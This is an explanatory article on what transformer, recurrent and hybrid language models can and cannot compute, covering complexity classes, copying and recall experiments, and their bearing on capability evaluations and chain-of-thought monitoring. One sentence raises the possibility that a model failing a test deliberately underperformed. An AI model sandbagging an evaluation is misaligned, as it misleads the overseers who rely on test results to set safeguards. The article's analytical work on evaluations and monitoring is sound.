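# What transformers and recurrent models cannot compute, and what that means for testing and overseeing AI

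## How transformers and recurrent models process a sequence

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Its architecture determines which operations the program performs, in what order, and how much it stores along the way. Training sets the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that the architecture leaves open. No choice of weights lets a model perform some tasks, because its architecture provides too little memory or too few sequential steps. Theorists have proved such limits for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and for recurrent models, the main alternative.

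Those proofs matter for two practices in AI safety, capability evaluation and chain-of-thought monitoring. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in software or finish a long task without help. Developers and government institutes use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model checks the reasoning that a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought) for signs of deception or dangerous plans. Monitoring works only to the extent that the model does the important reasoning through the written text.

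### Tokens and layers

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions and partly by transforming each vector on its own. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For example, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese model from July 2026, lists 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers.

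A standard transformer runs each of its layers once per token, whether the question is easy or hard. If a problem requires more sequential steps than the layers provide, the model has to generate intermediate tokens and take them back in as input, which is one reason chain of thought helps.

### Attention and its growing cache

Layers differ in how they bring in information from earlier in the text. An attention layer computes three vectors at each position t: a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The key works as a label, the value is the content behind the label, and the query specifies which labels are relevant at position t. The layer scores every key so far against the current query by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product, q_t · k_i). It turns the scores into weights that sum to one and outputs the weighted average of the values:

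w_(t,i) = exp(q_t · k_i) / [exp(q_t · k_1) + ... + exp(q_t · k_t)]

y_t = w_(t,1) v_1 + ... + w_(t,t) v_t

Researchers call this softmax attention. (Real models also rescale the scores first, which makes no difference here.) The exponential lets large scores dominate, so if a query matches one key much better than the rest, the output is very close to that key's value. Suppose a text gives Dana's locker number, then forty other people's, and ends with "Dana's locker is". With suitable weights, the query at the last position matches the key at the position of Dana's number, and the layer copies the number forward, largely regardless of how far back it appeared.

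During generation, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at each step. With full attention, this key-value cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a model with seven billion weights. At about 32,000 tokens, a single full attention layer needs 512 MiB, roughly half a gigabyte. A layer runs many attention operations, called heads, side by side, and letting groups of heads share keys and values reduces the cache to 128 MiB. Also adding a sliding window, which limits each position to the latest 4,096 tokens, reduces it to 16 MiB, but that layer then has no direct access to older tokens.

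### Recurrence with a fixed-size state

A recurrent layer keeps no record of individual tokens. It holds a state whose size never changes, and it folds each new token into that state. In linear recurrent models the update has this general form:

S_t = A_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

Here S_t, the state after token t, is a matrix (a rectangular grid of numbers). The term v_t k_t^T is a matrix of the same shape that contains the product of each entry of v_t with each entry of k_t. Adding it to the state stores the value v_t under the key k_t. To look up a value, the layer multiplies the state by a query q_t, giving y_t = S_t q_t. If the query equals a stored key of length one, and all the other stored keys are at right angles to it, the result is exactly the value stored under that key.

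The fixed size limits how far that second condition can be met. The keys in Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers have 96 entries per head, so at most 96 keys in a head can be at right angles to one another. Beyond that number, keys overlap, and a lookup returns the wanted value mixed with parts of others.

The matrix A_t determines what happens to the old contents. If A_t changes nothing, the state is simply the sum of everything stored so far, and the layer behaves like attention without the exponential. If A_t shrinks every entry a little, old material fades. A more selective choice comes from Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in several current models, where

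A_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T)

with α_t and β_t between 0 and 1, and I the matrix that leaves everything as it is. Take both numbers close to 1. The matrix then wipes whatever the state held under the key k_t, leaves the rest alone, and clears the way for the new value v_t. In other words the layer can overwrite one entry. (Gated DeltaNet multiplies from the right, S_(t-1) A_t, so that the wiping acts on the keys. The argument about parallel computation below works the same way on either side.)

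Older designs have simpler matrices. In S4, an early state-space model, A_t is the same for every token. In Mamba, a later one, A_t varies with the token but only scales each entry of the state, without mixing entries. The form of A_t determines which sequences of changes a model can follow.

One Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid uses 1.05 MiB of memory whether the text is 32,000 tokens long or a million. A full attention layer uses 485 times as much at 32,000 tokens, and its memory use grows as the text gets longer.

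### Parallel and serial computation

Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they had to update their state one token at a time. Training a large model means processing trillions of tokens on chips that do thousands of operations at once. If a model can't process token 1,000 until it has processed the previous 999, most of that hardware goes unused.

Linear updates escape the problem because two of them in a row amount to one. Write b_t for the new material v_t k_t^T, and apply two steps:

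S_2 = A_2 (A_1 S_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1) S_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)

The right-hand side is again a matrix times the old state plus a new term, and the computer can calculate both bracketed parts without knowing S_0. So it can merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, then merge the results in pairs until one remains. Eight steps take three rounds of merging, and a million take twenty. Programmers call this procedure a parallel scan.

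Now put a nonlinear function into the update, as classical recurrent networks do:

h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + x_t)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Two steps give tanh(W tanh(W h_0 + x_1) + x_2), which in general can't be rewritten as a single step of the original form. Because the steps don't combine into a compact form, the computer has to process the tokens in order.

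*M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that avoid computing the steps one at a time by treating them all as one large system of equations and solving it by repeated approximation. The number of rounds needed isn't known in advance, and the intermediate results take a lot of memory. The paper instead introduces a nonlinear recurrent layer that still computes the steps in order but suits modern chips. Swapping just one such layer into an existing hybrid model improved accuracy with little loss of training speed. The preference for linear updates therefore depends on what runs efficiently on today's hardware, and it could change.

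A calculation that can be done in a few parallel rounds does not need a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Designs that train quickly on long texts by working in parallel therefore give up some ability to carry out such chains. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues treat this tradeoff as the basic constraint on architecture: under standard assumptions, a model that can express every problem an ordinary computer solves efficiently could not process long sequences in parallel during training.

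"Recurrent" can refer to two kinds of processing, and a model can use either or both. Recurrence along the sequence carries a state from each token to the next. Recurrence in depth, or looping, runs the same layers several times before the model produces a token, which adds steps within that token.

### Hybrid models in use

Attention can look up earlier parts of a sequence exactly, but it needs more computation as the sequence grows. Recurrence needs less because it keeps a running memory, which loses detail. Many developers now put both kinds of layer in one model. *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, tallies the designs in his public gallery of language models. Of 138 entries as of early December 2026, 23 pair attention with DeltaNet-type or similar layers and another 8 pair it with Mamba-type layers, together a little over a fifth. The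 gallery is a selection, and it counts several versions of the same family separately, so the share is only a rough guide to the field.

| Model | Developer | Recurrent layers | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | NVIDIA | Mamba type | 2025 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 2025 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | February 2026 |
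| Olmo Hybrid | Allen Institute for AI | Gated DeltaNet | 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Mamba type | by June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention | July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | DeltaNet type | by August 2026 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | Kimi Delta Attention | by August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention | October 2026 |

Kimi Delta Attention is Moonshot's variant of Gated DeltaNet. The "by" dates come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) and show when each model entered the gallery, which may be later than its release.

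The Kimi models are hybrids that combine recurrent and attention layers. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 are recurrent and 24 use attention. Raschka (2026) explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 recurrent layers but changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which each query reaches at most 2,048 earlier positions. The layer makes a new selection at every step and can choose any earlier token, whereas a sliding window discards old ones. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October the model scored 55 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. Hybrids now perform well enough that evaluators can't put off considering them.

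Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* reports that one developer returned to regular attention after finding that linear attention worked on ordinary prompts but was less accurate on reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) presents evidence that in trained hybrids, the recurrent layers help to build the query and the attention layers then use it to do the lookup. If that holds widely, the recurrent layers affect what the model retrieves, so they are more than a backup memory.

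Hybrid models also differ in ways that matter to the theory. Olmo Hybrid doubles β_t in the formula above, which lets the matrix flip the sign of part of the state as well as erase it. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 lack this change, so a proof about Olmo Hybrid may not apply to them.

### Circuits and complexity classes

To prove that no setting of a model's weights solves a task, theorists usually replace the model with something simpler, a network of gates called a circuit. Each gate takes in some true-or-false signals and puts out one. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another even with unlimited hardware. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length,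 and study how size and depth grow with input length. In all the classes below, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using threshold gates, which output "true" when at least a set number of their inputs are true. Deciding whether a motion has passed is a TC0 problem because one threshold gate can check whether it has enough votes, however many voters there are. Working out whether a light is on after many people have flipped its switch is also in TC0, because the answer depends only on the number of flips, which threshold gates can count.

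NC1 allows circuit depth to grow, but only with the logarithm of the input length, and each gate takes two inputs. The standard example is a shell game with five balls, where the input is a list of swaps (1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and so on) and the circuit must output where ball 5 ended up. The order of the swaps matters, but a circuit can still merge neighbouring swaps into combined rearrangements, then merge those, and finish in a logarithmic number of rounds. The shell game is among the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that a constant-depth threshold circuit for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

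P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. One example is finding the value of the last cell in a long spreadsheet of true-or-false cells, where each cell depends on two cells above it. Filling in the spreadsheet from top to bottom is easy. Nobody knows a way to reach the last cell in far fewer rounds of parallel work for every such spreadsheet, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

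Every problem in TC0 is in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is in P. TC0 is conjectured to be smaller than NC1, and NC1 smaller than P, but neither has been proved. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) note in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that no one had proved unconditionally that any problem in P lies outside TC0, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still describes the gap between TC0 and NC1 as unproven.

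Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers fall inside TC0 if they have a fixed number of layers and answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Roughly, each layer takes weighted sums over the whole text, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth, and a fixed stack of constant-depth layers still has constant depth. If TC0 and NC1 differ, which has not been proved, no transformer of this kind can play the five-ball shell game correctly at every length.

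Nearly all specialists accept the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ, but such widely held beliefs can be wrong. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a popular conjecture about how long any algorithm must take on certain logic puzzles. As a result, he lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% when the same two companies proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which most people expected to be true. These results don't directly concern TC0 and NC1, but they suggest reading "under standard conjectures" as a condition that could fail.

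The limits on recurrent memory don't depend on unproven assumptions in complexity theory. A state of b bits can take only 2^b different values, so it can't distinguish more than 2^b different inputs.

### Expressible, learnable, observed

When someone says that a model "can't" do a task, they may mean that no weights solve it, that training does not find weights that do, or that this particular model failed a test. People often confuse these claims, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

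A claim that no weights solve a task is a claim about expressivity, and it requires a proof. Such proofs cover every possible weight setting, including those that no training run would ever reach. However, they apply only when inputs can be arbitrarily long, because a large enough network could in principle store all the answers for any fixed length. The shell game result, for example, rules out a transformer that is right on every sequence of swaps, however long, but a transformer could still be right on every sequence of up to fifty swaps. Other proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

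Experiments are needed to show whether training finds a solution. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained transformers, S4 and Mamba on shell-game problems and found that none of them learned the task with a fixed number of layers, while a simple nonlinear recurrent network learned it with one. This fits the theory. But the same models also struggled on easier tracking problems, where it was not known whether they could express a solution. We can't tell from the scores alone whether those failures come from the architecture or the training. Some may come from the training, and different data or a longer run might change the result.

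A failed test is even weaker evidence. The model may have misread the instructions, run out of tokens, refused, or deliberately underperformed, and it might pass with a different prompt.

If no weights solve a task, no training run will produce a model that is right on every input. But low scores, even repeated ones, don't show that the architecture was the obstacle. A model can score perfectly on twenty swaps even when a proof shows that it must eventually go wrong, because the proof doesn't give the length at which errors begin.

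## Copying a string from the input

In the copying task, a model reads a string of tokens followed by a marker, then has to write out the same string. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a small transformer can copy very long strings, but that every model with a fixed-size state fails once the string is long enough. The proof gives this length, so it can be compared with the length at which real models fail. They also trained and tested models to see whether the gap appears in practice. Language models need the same ability, on a smaller scale, to quote a clause from a contract or reuse a long file name.

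### The counting argument

When the marker arrives, all the information a recurrent model has about the string is in its state. That state determines the first token the model writes. The state and that token determine the next state, which determines the second token, and so on. The entire output is therefore a function of the state at the marker. If the state has b bits, it can take at most 2^b values, so the model can produce at most 2^b different outputs.

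With D possible tokens there are D^L strings of length L, and each output is the right answer for only one of them. If all strings are equally likely, then

chance of a perfect copy ≤ 2^b / D^L

A model with a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible states, so it could in principle copy all 676 two-letter strings. It can copy at most 5.8% of the 17,576 three-letter strings, and each additional letter divides that maximum by 26. In general, a model with a b-bit state fails on more than half of the strings of length L from an alphabet of D symbols once L × log2(D) exceeds b + 1.

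The proof holds for any number of weights, any amount of time per update, and both linear and nonlinear updates. It assumes that the string is random, that the model reads it once, and that a single wrong token counts as failure. Unlike a random string, ordinary text has patterns, so a model can store a passage in fewer bits than the formula gives.

A transformer avoids this bound because its key-value cache grows with the input, but it still has to store the string. Any model that copies random strings needs about L × log2(D) bits of memory for the input, and Jelassi and colleagues show that their transformer's memory use is within logarithmic factors of that minimum.

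### Copying with two layers of attention

The transformer in the proof copies a string much as a person might copy a long serial number by hand. It takes the last n tokens it wrote, finds the same run in the original, and writes the token that comes next. Suppose n is 3, the string begins g x k b q m w, and the model has written g x k b q. The last three tokens it wrote are k b q, and m follows them in the original, so the model writes m.

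The first layer can list the run of n tokens before each position. Each of its heads averages the token vectors in a short window, with a different window length for each head. Subtracting scaled averages recovers individual vectors. For example, three times the average of the last three vectors, minus twice the average of the last two, is exactly the vector from two places back. Each position's key is the list of the n tokens before it, and its value is the token at that position. The query is the list of the latest n tokens, including the current one.

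The second layer needs only one head, which compares the query with every key. A key that matches in all n places gets the top score, and every other key scores lower by at least a fixed margin. Large weights stretch that margin until nearly all the attention falls on the matching position, and the head outputs the token there. (At the start of the copy, before the model has written n tokens, the construction counts places from the two special markers instead.)

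This method fails only if a run of n tokens occurs twice in the string, because then two keys match. For random strings, the chance of a repeat is below L² / D^n. With 26 letters and runs of five, this bound is under 1% for a string of 300 letters and about 8% for 1,000. With runs of eight, the bound for 1,000 letters is below one in 200,000. Doubling n roughly squares the length the model can handle, so the width of the vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

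### Training small models to copy

To see whether training finds such weights, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights to copy strings of random letters. They also trained an LSTM, an older nonlinear recurrent network, with about 40 million weights, the largest they could get to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM never learned the task. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed about ten times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed a hundred times as many as the transformers.

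They then trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens until every model copied them perfectly, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than 50 tokens. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded token positions. Rotary encoding (RoPE), a common method, did worse than the alternatives. A transformer with windowed heads like those in the proof stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens, although its training context was only 420 tokens long.

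To test whether the trained transformer copied by matching runs of tokens, the researchers planted repeated runs in the test strings. Accuracy fell when the repeats were five or more tokens long, but shorter repeats made little difference. A program that matches runs of exactly five tokens would also have scored about the same as this transformer at each length. Both results are what the construction predicts, but the evidence is indirect because nobody traced the computation inside the model.

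Another experiment varied how much the model had to remember. The model saw a string and a short run of tokens from it, and had to produce the tokens that followed that run. When the run came after the string, the recurrent models did poorly beyond their training length, because they had to keep the whole string in case any part of it was needed. When the run came first, they could ignore everything that didn't match it, and they stayed perfect at longer lengths, even beating some of the transformers. A long input is no obstacle in itself if the model has to keep very little of it. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, reports a result consistent with this. A small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens learned to recall which token had followed a given cue, and made no errors on sequences of a million tokens.

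### Pythia and Mamba

Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, using models of about 410 million to 2.8 billion weights trained on ordinary text. Both families learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, split into tokens in the same way. Mamba predicts that text better. At 2.8 billion weights, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is 6.22, against 6.73 for Pythia. So if Mamba copies worse, the reason isn't that it is a weaker language model in general.

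Each prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to write a third copy without a mistake. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, hurt Mamba more than Pythia, and the largest Mamba copied none of the 300-token strings correctly. The gap was even wider on strings of random letters, which a Pythia with 1.4 billion weights copied correctly almost every time.

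In the phone-book test, the model reads a list of made-up names and numbers, sees two worked examples and has to give one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. On questions about short paragraphs, the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba did about equally well. Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs got longer, though that comparison used only 50 questions.

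### Five million tokens against three hundred

The size of the largest Mamba's state is easy to work out. Dao and Gu (2026), in *mamba-ssm 2.3.2.post1*, the documentation for the official software, list 64 layers with vectors of 2,560 numbers. By default each layer doubles that width to 5,120 channels and keeps 16 state numbers per channel:

64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 numbers

At 16 bits per number, that makes 83,886,080 bits. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the vocabulary as 50,277 tokens, so one random token takes log2(50,277), or about 15.6 bits. Dividing gives the length at which the theorem starts to rule out reliable copying:

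83,886,080 / 15.6 ≈ 5.4 million tokens

These assumptions keep the limit low. The file for a related model of the same size, also on Hugging Face, specifies 32-bit numbers, which would double the limit. The layers also keep a small buffer of their latest inputs, and counting it would raise the limit by up to a quarter.

The model scored zero on strings of 300 tokens, about 18,000 times shorter than the theorem's limit. Three hundred tokens contain at most 4,700 bits, or 0.006% of the state. The phone book doesn't illustrate the theorem either, because its seventy ten-digit numbers contain only about 2,300 bits.

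The small models trained from scratch also had more than enough state to hold the string. The best of those Mamba models had 24 layers of width 1,024 and 32 state numbers per channel, or about 1.6 million state numbers if the width doubles inside each layer, as usual. A string of 300 random letters contains 1,410 bits, so the model had over a thousand state numbers for every bit. It still needed a hundred times as much data as the transformer.

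The theorem is true, but it doesn't explain the failures that made the paper well known. In a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Jelassi and colleagues blame those failures on fixed-size memory and write that any model with such a memory will have the same issues. That is right for strings of many millions of tokens, but it doesn't follow for strings of 300 tokens. In the paper, they are more careful, noting that the large Mamba models may have enough bits to hold the text and attributing the gap to an architectural bias that makes copying easier for transformers.

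Part of the mismatch arises because counting bits ignores interference between stored items and the fading of old ones. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured usable capacity by training single recurrent layers of several designs only to copy random tokens. The layers copied about one token correctly for every 30 numbers in the state. With the experiment's vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, this is 0.4 bits per number, while the theorem allows for 16 or 32.

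One layer of the large Mamba has 81,920 numbers in its state, so at the same rate it could hold about 2,700 tokens. This estimate is rough because Mamba updates its state differently, has a larger vocabulary, and has 64 such layers in the full model. But even 2,700 tokens is nine times the length at which the model scored zero. Interference can explain most of the gap between five million and 300, but something else must explain the rest.

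### Later tests of recurrent and hybrid models

The models in the 2024 comparison were small even for that year, but the gap persists at eight billion weights. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compares a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 (the next version of the design) of that size. The transformer answered almost every phone-book question correctly up to 4,096 tokens, its full training length. Both Mamba models started making mistakes at about 500 tokens, and tripling Mamba-2's training data didn't eliminate them. The wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the correct places, so the state contained some information about each entry, but not enough to reproduce the number.

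The same study tested a 56-layer hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, only 4 attention layers, and 28 layers that don't move information between tokens. It scored nearly perfectly on the phone-book task up to 4,096 tokens, and further training on longer texts extended that range. The counting bound doesn't apply to a model with even a few attention layers.

Other hybrids have done less well on inputs longer than those they were trained on. According to *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025), simple combinations of attention and recurrence failed on tasks that needed both recall and state tracking, because the attention let the model learn shortcuts. Delaying the use of attention during training fixed this.

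Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) present more direct evidence against the capacity explanation in *Beyond State Capacity*. They gave Mamba-2 models with seven to eight billion weights the name to look up before the phone book, so the state only had to hold one phone number. Accuracy still fell as the book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

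Yarden and colleagues traced the problem to the gates, the numbers that control how strongly each token changes the state. Each layer computes its gates from the current token's vector alone, and that vector doesn't reflect the match between the entry and the name until around the tenth layer. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the phone number have already processed it without storing it. When the researchers manually increased the gates at the ten tokens of the right number, accuracy became nearly perfect. The small recurrent models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on a similar task, with the search term first, did not have this problem, so training on the task may be enough to set the gates properly.

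Lindqvist and Orvieto tested how training affects the copying of whole passages. They trained two language models of about 340 million weights on ordinary text, one with standard attention and one with DeltaNet, a relative of the recurrent layers in current hybrids. In this test, each model received the correct preceding tokens at every step, which makes the task easier than writing the whole copy unaided. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the attention model got 95.4% of tokens right and DeltaNet got 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than the 50% it could guess without seeing the passage.

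They then fine-tuned both models on copying. DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%, with no change to its architecture or state size. That still leaves about eight wrong tokens per passage, so the model would rarely pass the all-or-nothing test from 2024. After more training on longer passages, it reached 98% at 16,384 tokens. The fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on text the model had not just read, from 49.4% to 22.4%. An evaluator who sees a recurrent model fail to copy therefore learns little about what the same model could do after fine-tuning.

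The form of the update matters even when the state size is equal. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's single-layer tests with 4,096 random tokens, accuracy was 90% for DeltaNet, 88% for Gated DeltaNet and 48.5% for Kimi Delta Attention, a layer used in Moonshot's Kimi models. Kimi Delta Attention can set a separate rate of forgetting for each channel, but in many channels training never brought that rate close enough to zero, so the layer kept erasing what it had stored. The Kimi models also have attention layers, so this figure doesn't predict how well they copy.

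Exact copying also remains hard for the strongest models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (July 2026) reports tests on strings made from two symbols, at lengths from 128 to about 4,000, and on Python lists of 200 to 500 items. Every model became less accurate as the input grew. Accuracy also fell as the strings contained more near-repeats of the same segment, which copying by matching runs handles poorly. Repeats are hard to avoid with only two symbols, because a run has to be about 24 tokens long to be as distinctive as five random letters.

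## Looking up information given earlier in the input

Models rarely have to repeat a whole string. More often they need one item from it, such as the value of a variable from 200 lines earlier. In associative recall, a model meets a cue that appeared earlier in the input and has to produce what came with it. A small test looks like this:

K 7 R 2 M 9 T 4 → M ?

The answer is 9. Designers of new architectures used to check their models with a single question of this kind, over a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Several designs without attention passed perfectly, yet predicted real text less well than transformers did. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, concluded that the test was too easy. Ordinary text requires many lookups, at unpredictable places, over a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. Their multi-query version asks for several in one pass:

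K 7 R 2 M 9 T 4 → M ? K ? T ?

The answers are 9, 7 and 4. In general, the model has to check at every position whether the current token has appeared before and, if so, output the token that followed it.

Most of the attention-free models in *Zoology* were gated convolutions. Their layers weight earlier tokens only by how far back they are. This works poorly for recall, because a key can be any distance from its query. In tests with two-layer models, the gated convolutions needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. Attention models solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens with vectors of 64 numbers.

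### How much of the gap comes from recall

Arora and colleagues trained 17 models on the same text and compared their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. To find the tokens that need recall, they used a simple rule. A token counts if it completes a pair of neighbouring tokens that occurred earlier in the same text, and if that pair appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. In an article about Tim Rice, the second "Rice" after "Tim" would count. The "the" in "of the" would not, since a model can learn that pair by heart. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text. Recall's share of the gap between a model and a transformer is then

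share = 6.4% × (extra loss on recall tokens) / (extra loss on all tokens)

For example, an H3 model (a gated convolution) had a loss of 1.91 on recall tokens, compared with 0.77 for a transformer of similar size. Recall tokens are 6.4% of all tokens, so this difference of 1.14 adds 0.073 to the average loss, about four fifths of the overall gap of 0.09. (The paper's own figure for this model is 88%.) Across the attention-free models, recall tokens accounted for an average of 82% of the gap, ranging from 40% for convolutions without gating to 100% for an early RWKV. A transformer with 70 million weights predicted recall tokens better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

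The 82% figure, which people still quote, describes designs from 2023. In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto applied nearly the same rule to newer recurrent layers in models of about 340 million weights. DeltaNet's loss was 0.18 higher than the transformer's on recall tokens and 0.04 higher on the rest. Only 1.7% of tokens in their text needed recall, so by the formula, recall accounts for about 7% of DeltaNet's gap. Even at the earlier rate of 6.4%, recall would account for less than a quarter of the gap. Kimi Delta Attention predicted text slightly better than the transformer on average, but its loss on recall tokens was 0.12 higher. Average prediction error can therefore hide weak recall completely, so evaluators have to test recall directly.

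The wording of a test also affects how large the gap between architectures appears. The newer recurrent models were weakest where the same token came before both mentions of a rare word and the first mention was at least 512 tokens back. To see how this affects questions about a document, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in each document with a different one and checked whether the model gave the replacement. With an ordinary question, the transformer gave it 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. An evaluator who used only ordinary questions would have seen a difference of only 2 percentage points between the architectures.

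### Trading memory for recall

A larger state can hold more pairs. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) measured multi-query recall in six kinds of layer while varying their memory. Within each kind, more memory almost always improved recall, but some kinds recalled much better than others with the same amount of memory. The paper also proved that any recurrent model needs a number of state bits proportional to the input length to answer every query correctly. This result is closely related to the counting bound for copying.

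Their own design, Based, combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over a window of about 64 tokens. A developer can adjust the tradeoff by enlarging either part to increase recall. The following results compare models of about 1.3 billion weights, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Model | Tokens generated per millisecond | Extracting facts from documents (FDA test) | Short common-sense questions |
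|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.99 | 73.2% | 47.6% |
| Based | 24.3 | 24.4% | 46.7% |
| Mamba | 25.7 | 12.9% | 46.8% |

Based, Mamba and the transformer perform almost equally well on short questions. On documents, Based does twice as well as Mamba but only a third as well as the transformer.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) derives how large a model's state must be to recall facts from its input. In a simplified Mamba layer with a state of N × D numbers, the model compresses each key and value into a short vector, and these vectors are only roughly at right angles to each other. Looking up one fact therefore picks up interference from every other fact, with random sign and a size of about 1/√(ND). With F facts, the interference adds up to about √(F/(ND)). The right answer must also outscore every other token in a vocabulary of V tokens, and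 the largest of V random disturbances is about √(2 log V) times the typical one. The lookup is therefore reliable once ND exceeds some constant times F × log V. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, so a better compression method cannot change the growth rate.

Measurements on other linear layers fit this well. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a layer recalls about one pair per 32 numbers of state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one per 36 when the vocabulary is four times larger. Changing the number of weights while keeping the state size fixed made little difference. A DeltaNet layer with the same state size as one layer in their language models, trained only for this task, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token input.

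### Chain of thought does not restore what the state has lost

*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that the extra steps a recurrent model gains from written reasoning can't make up for weak recall once the input is too large for the model's state. Suppose one person runs a recurrent model on a long document and sends only the final state to a colleague, who adds a question and lets the model write any amount of reasoning. Everything the model writes depends on that state and that question. If the state has too few bits to answer every question the colleague might ask, the model will answer some of them wrongly, however long the reasoning is. A transformer of fixed size can solve the same lookup tasks without any written reasoning.

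The limit also affects problems that don't look like lookups, such as deciding whether a list of points and the links between them forms a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. In the proof, each ordinary point links to one of two hubs, according to a secret bit. The last link in the list then joins two neighbouring ordinary points. If their bits differ, this link connects the two halves into a tree, but if their bits are equal, it closes a loop. Because the last link could join any two neighbouring points, the model has to store some information about every bit before reading that link.

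Wen and colleagues then proved that either of two additions removes the limit. The first is ordinary software that searches the input for a pattern the model writes and appends the match. A tool that only returns the token after a given token is not enough, because it fails on questions such as "what is the 500th token?" if every second token is the same filler. With pattern search and chain of thought, a small recurrent model can solve every problem in P. The second addition, one attention layer at the end of the model, has the same effect. Coding agents usually have a text-search command, so testing a recurrent model without one may understate what it can do in use.

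The experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test it. Small Mamba models with chain of thought got worse at the tree problem as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 points, while search or an added attention layer made them nearly perfect. But the secret bits of a 64-point graph would fit into four 16-bit numbers, so lack of memory can't explain those failures. As with copying, the small models fail on problems far smaller than those the theorem applies to.

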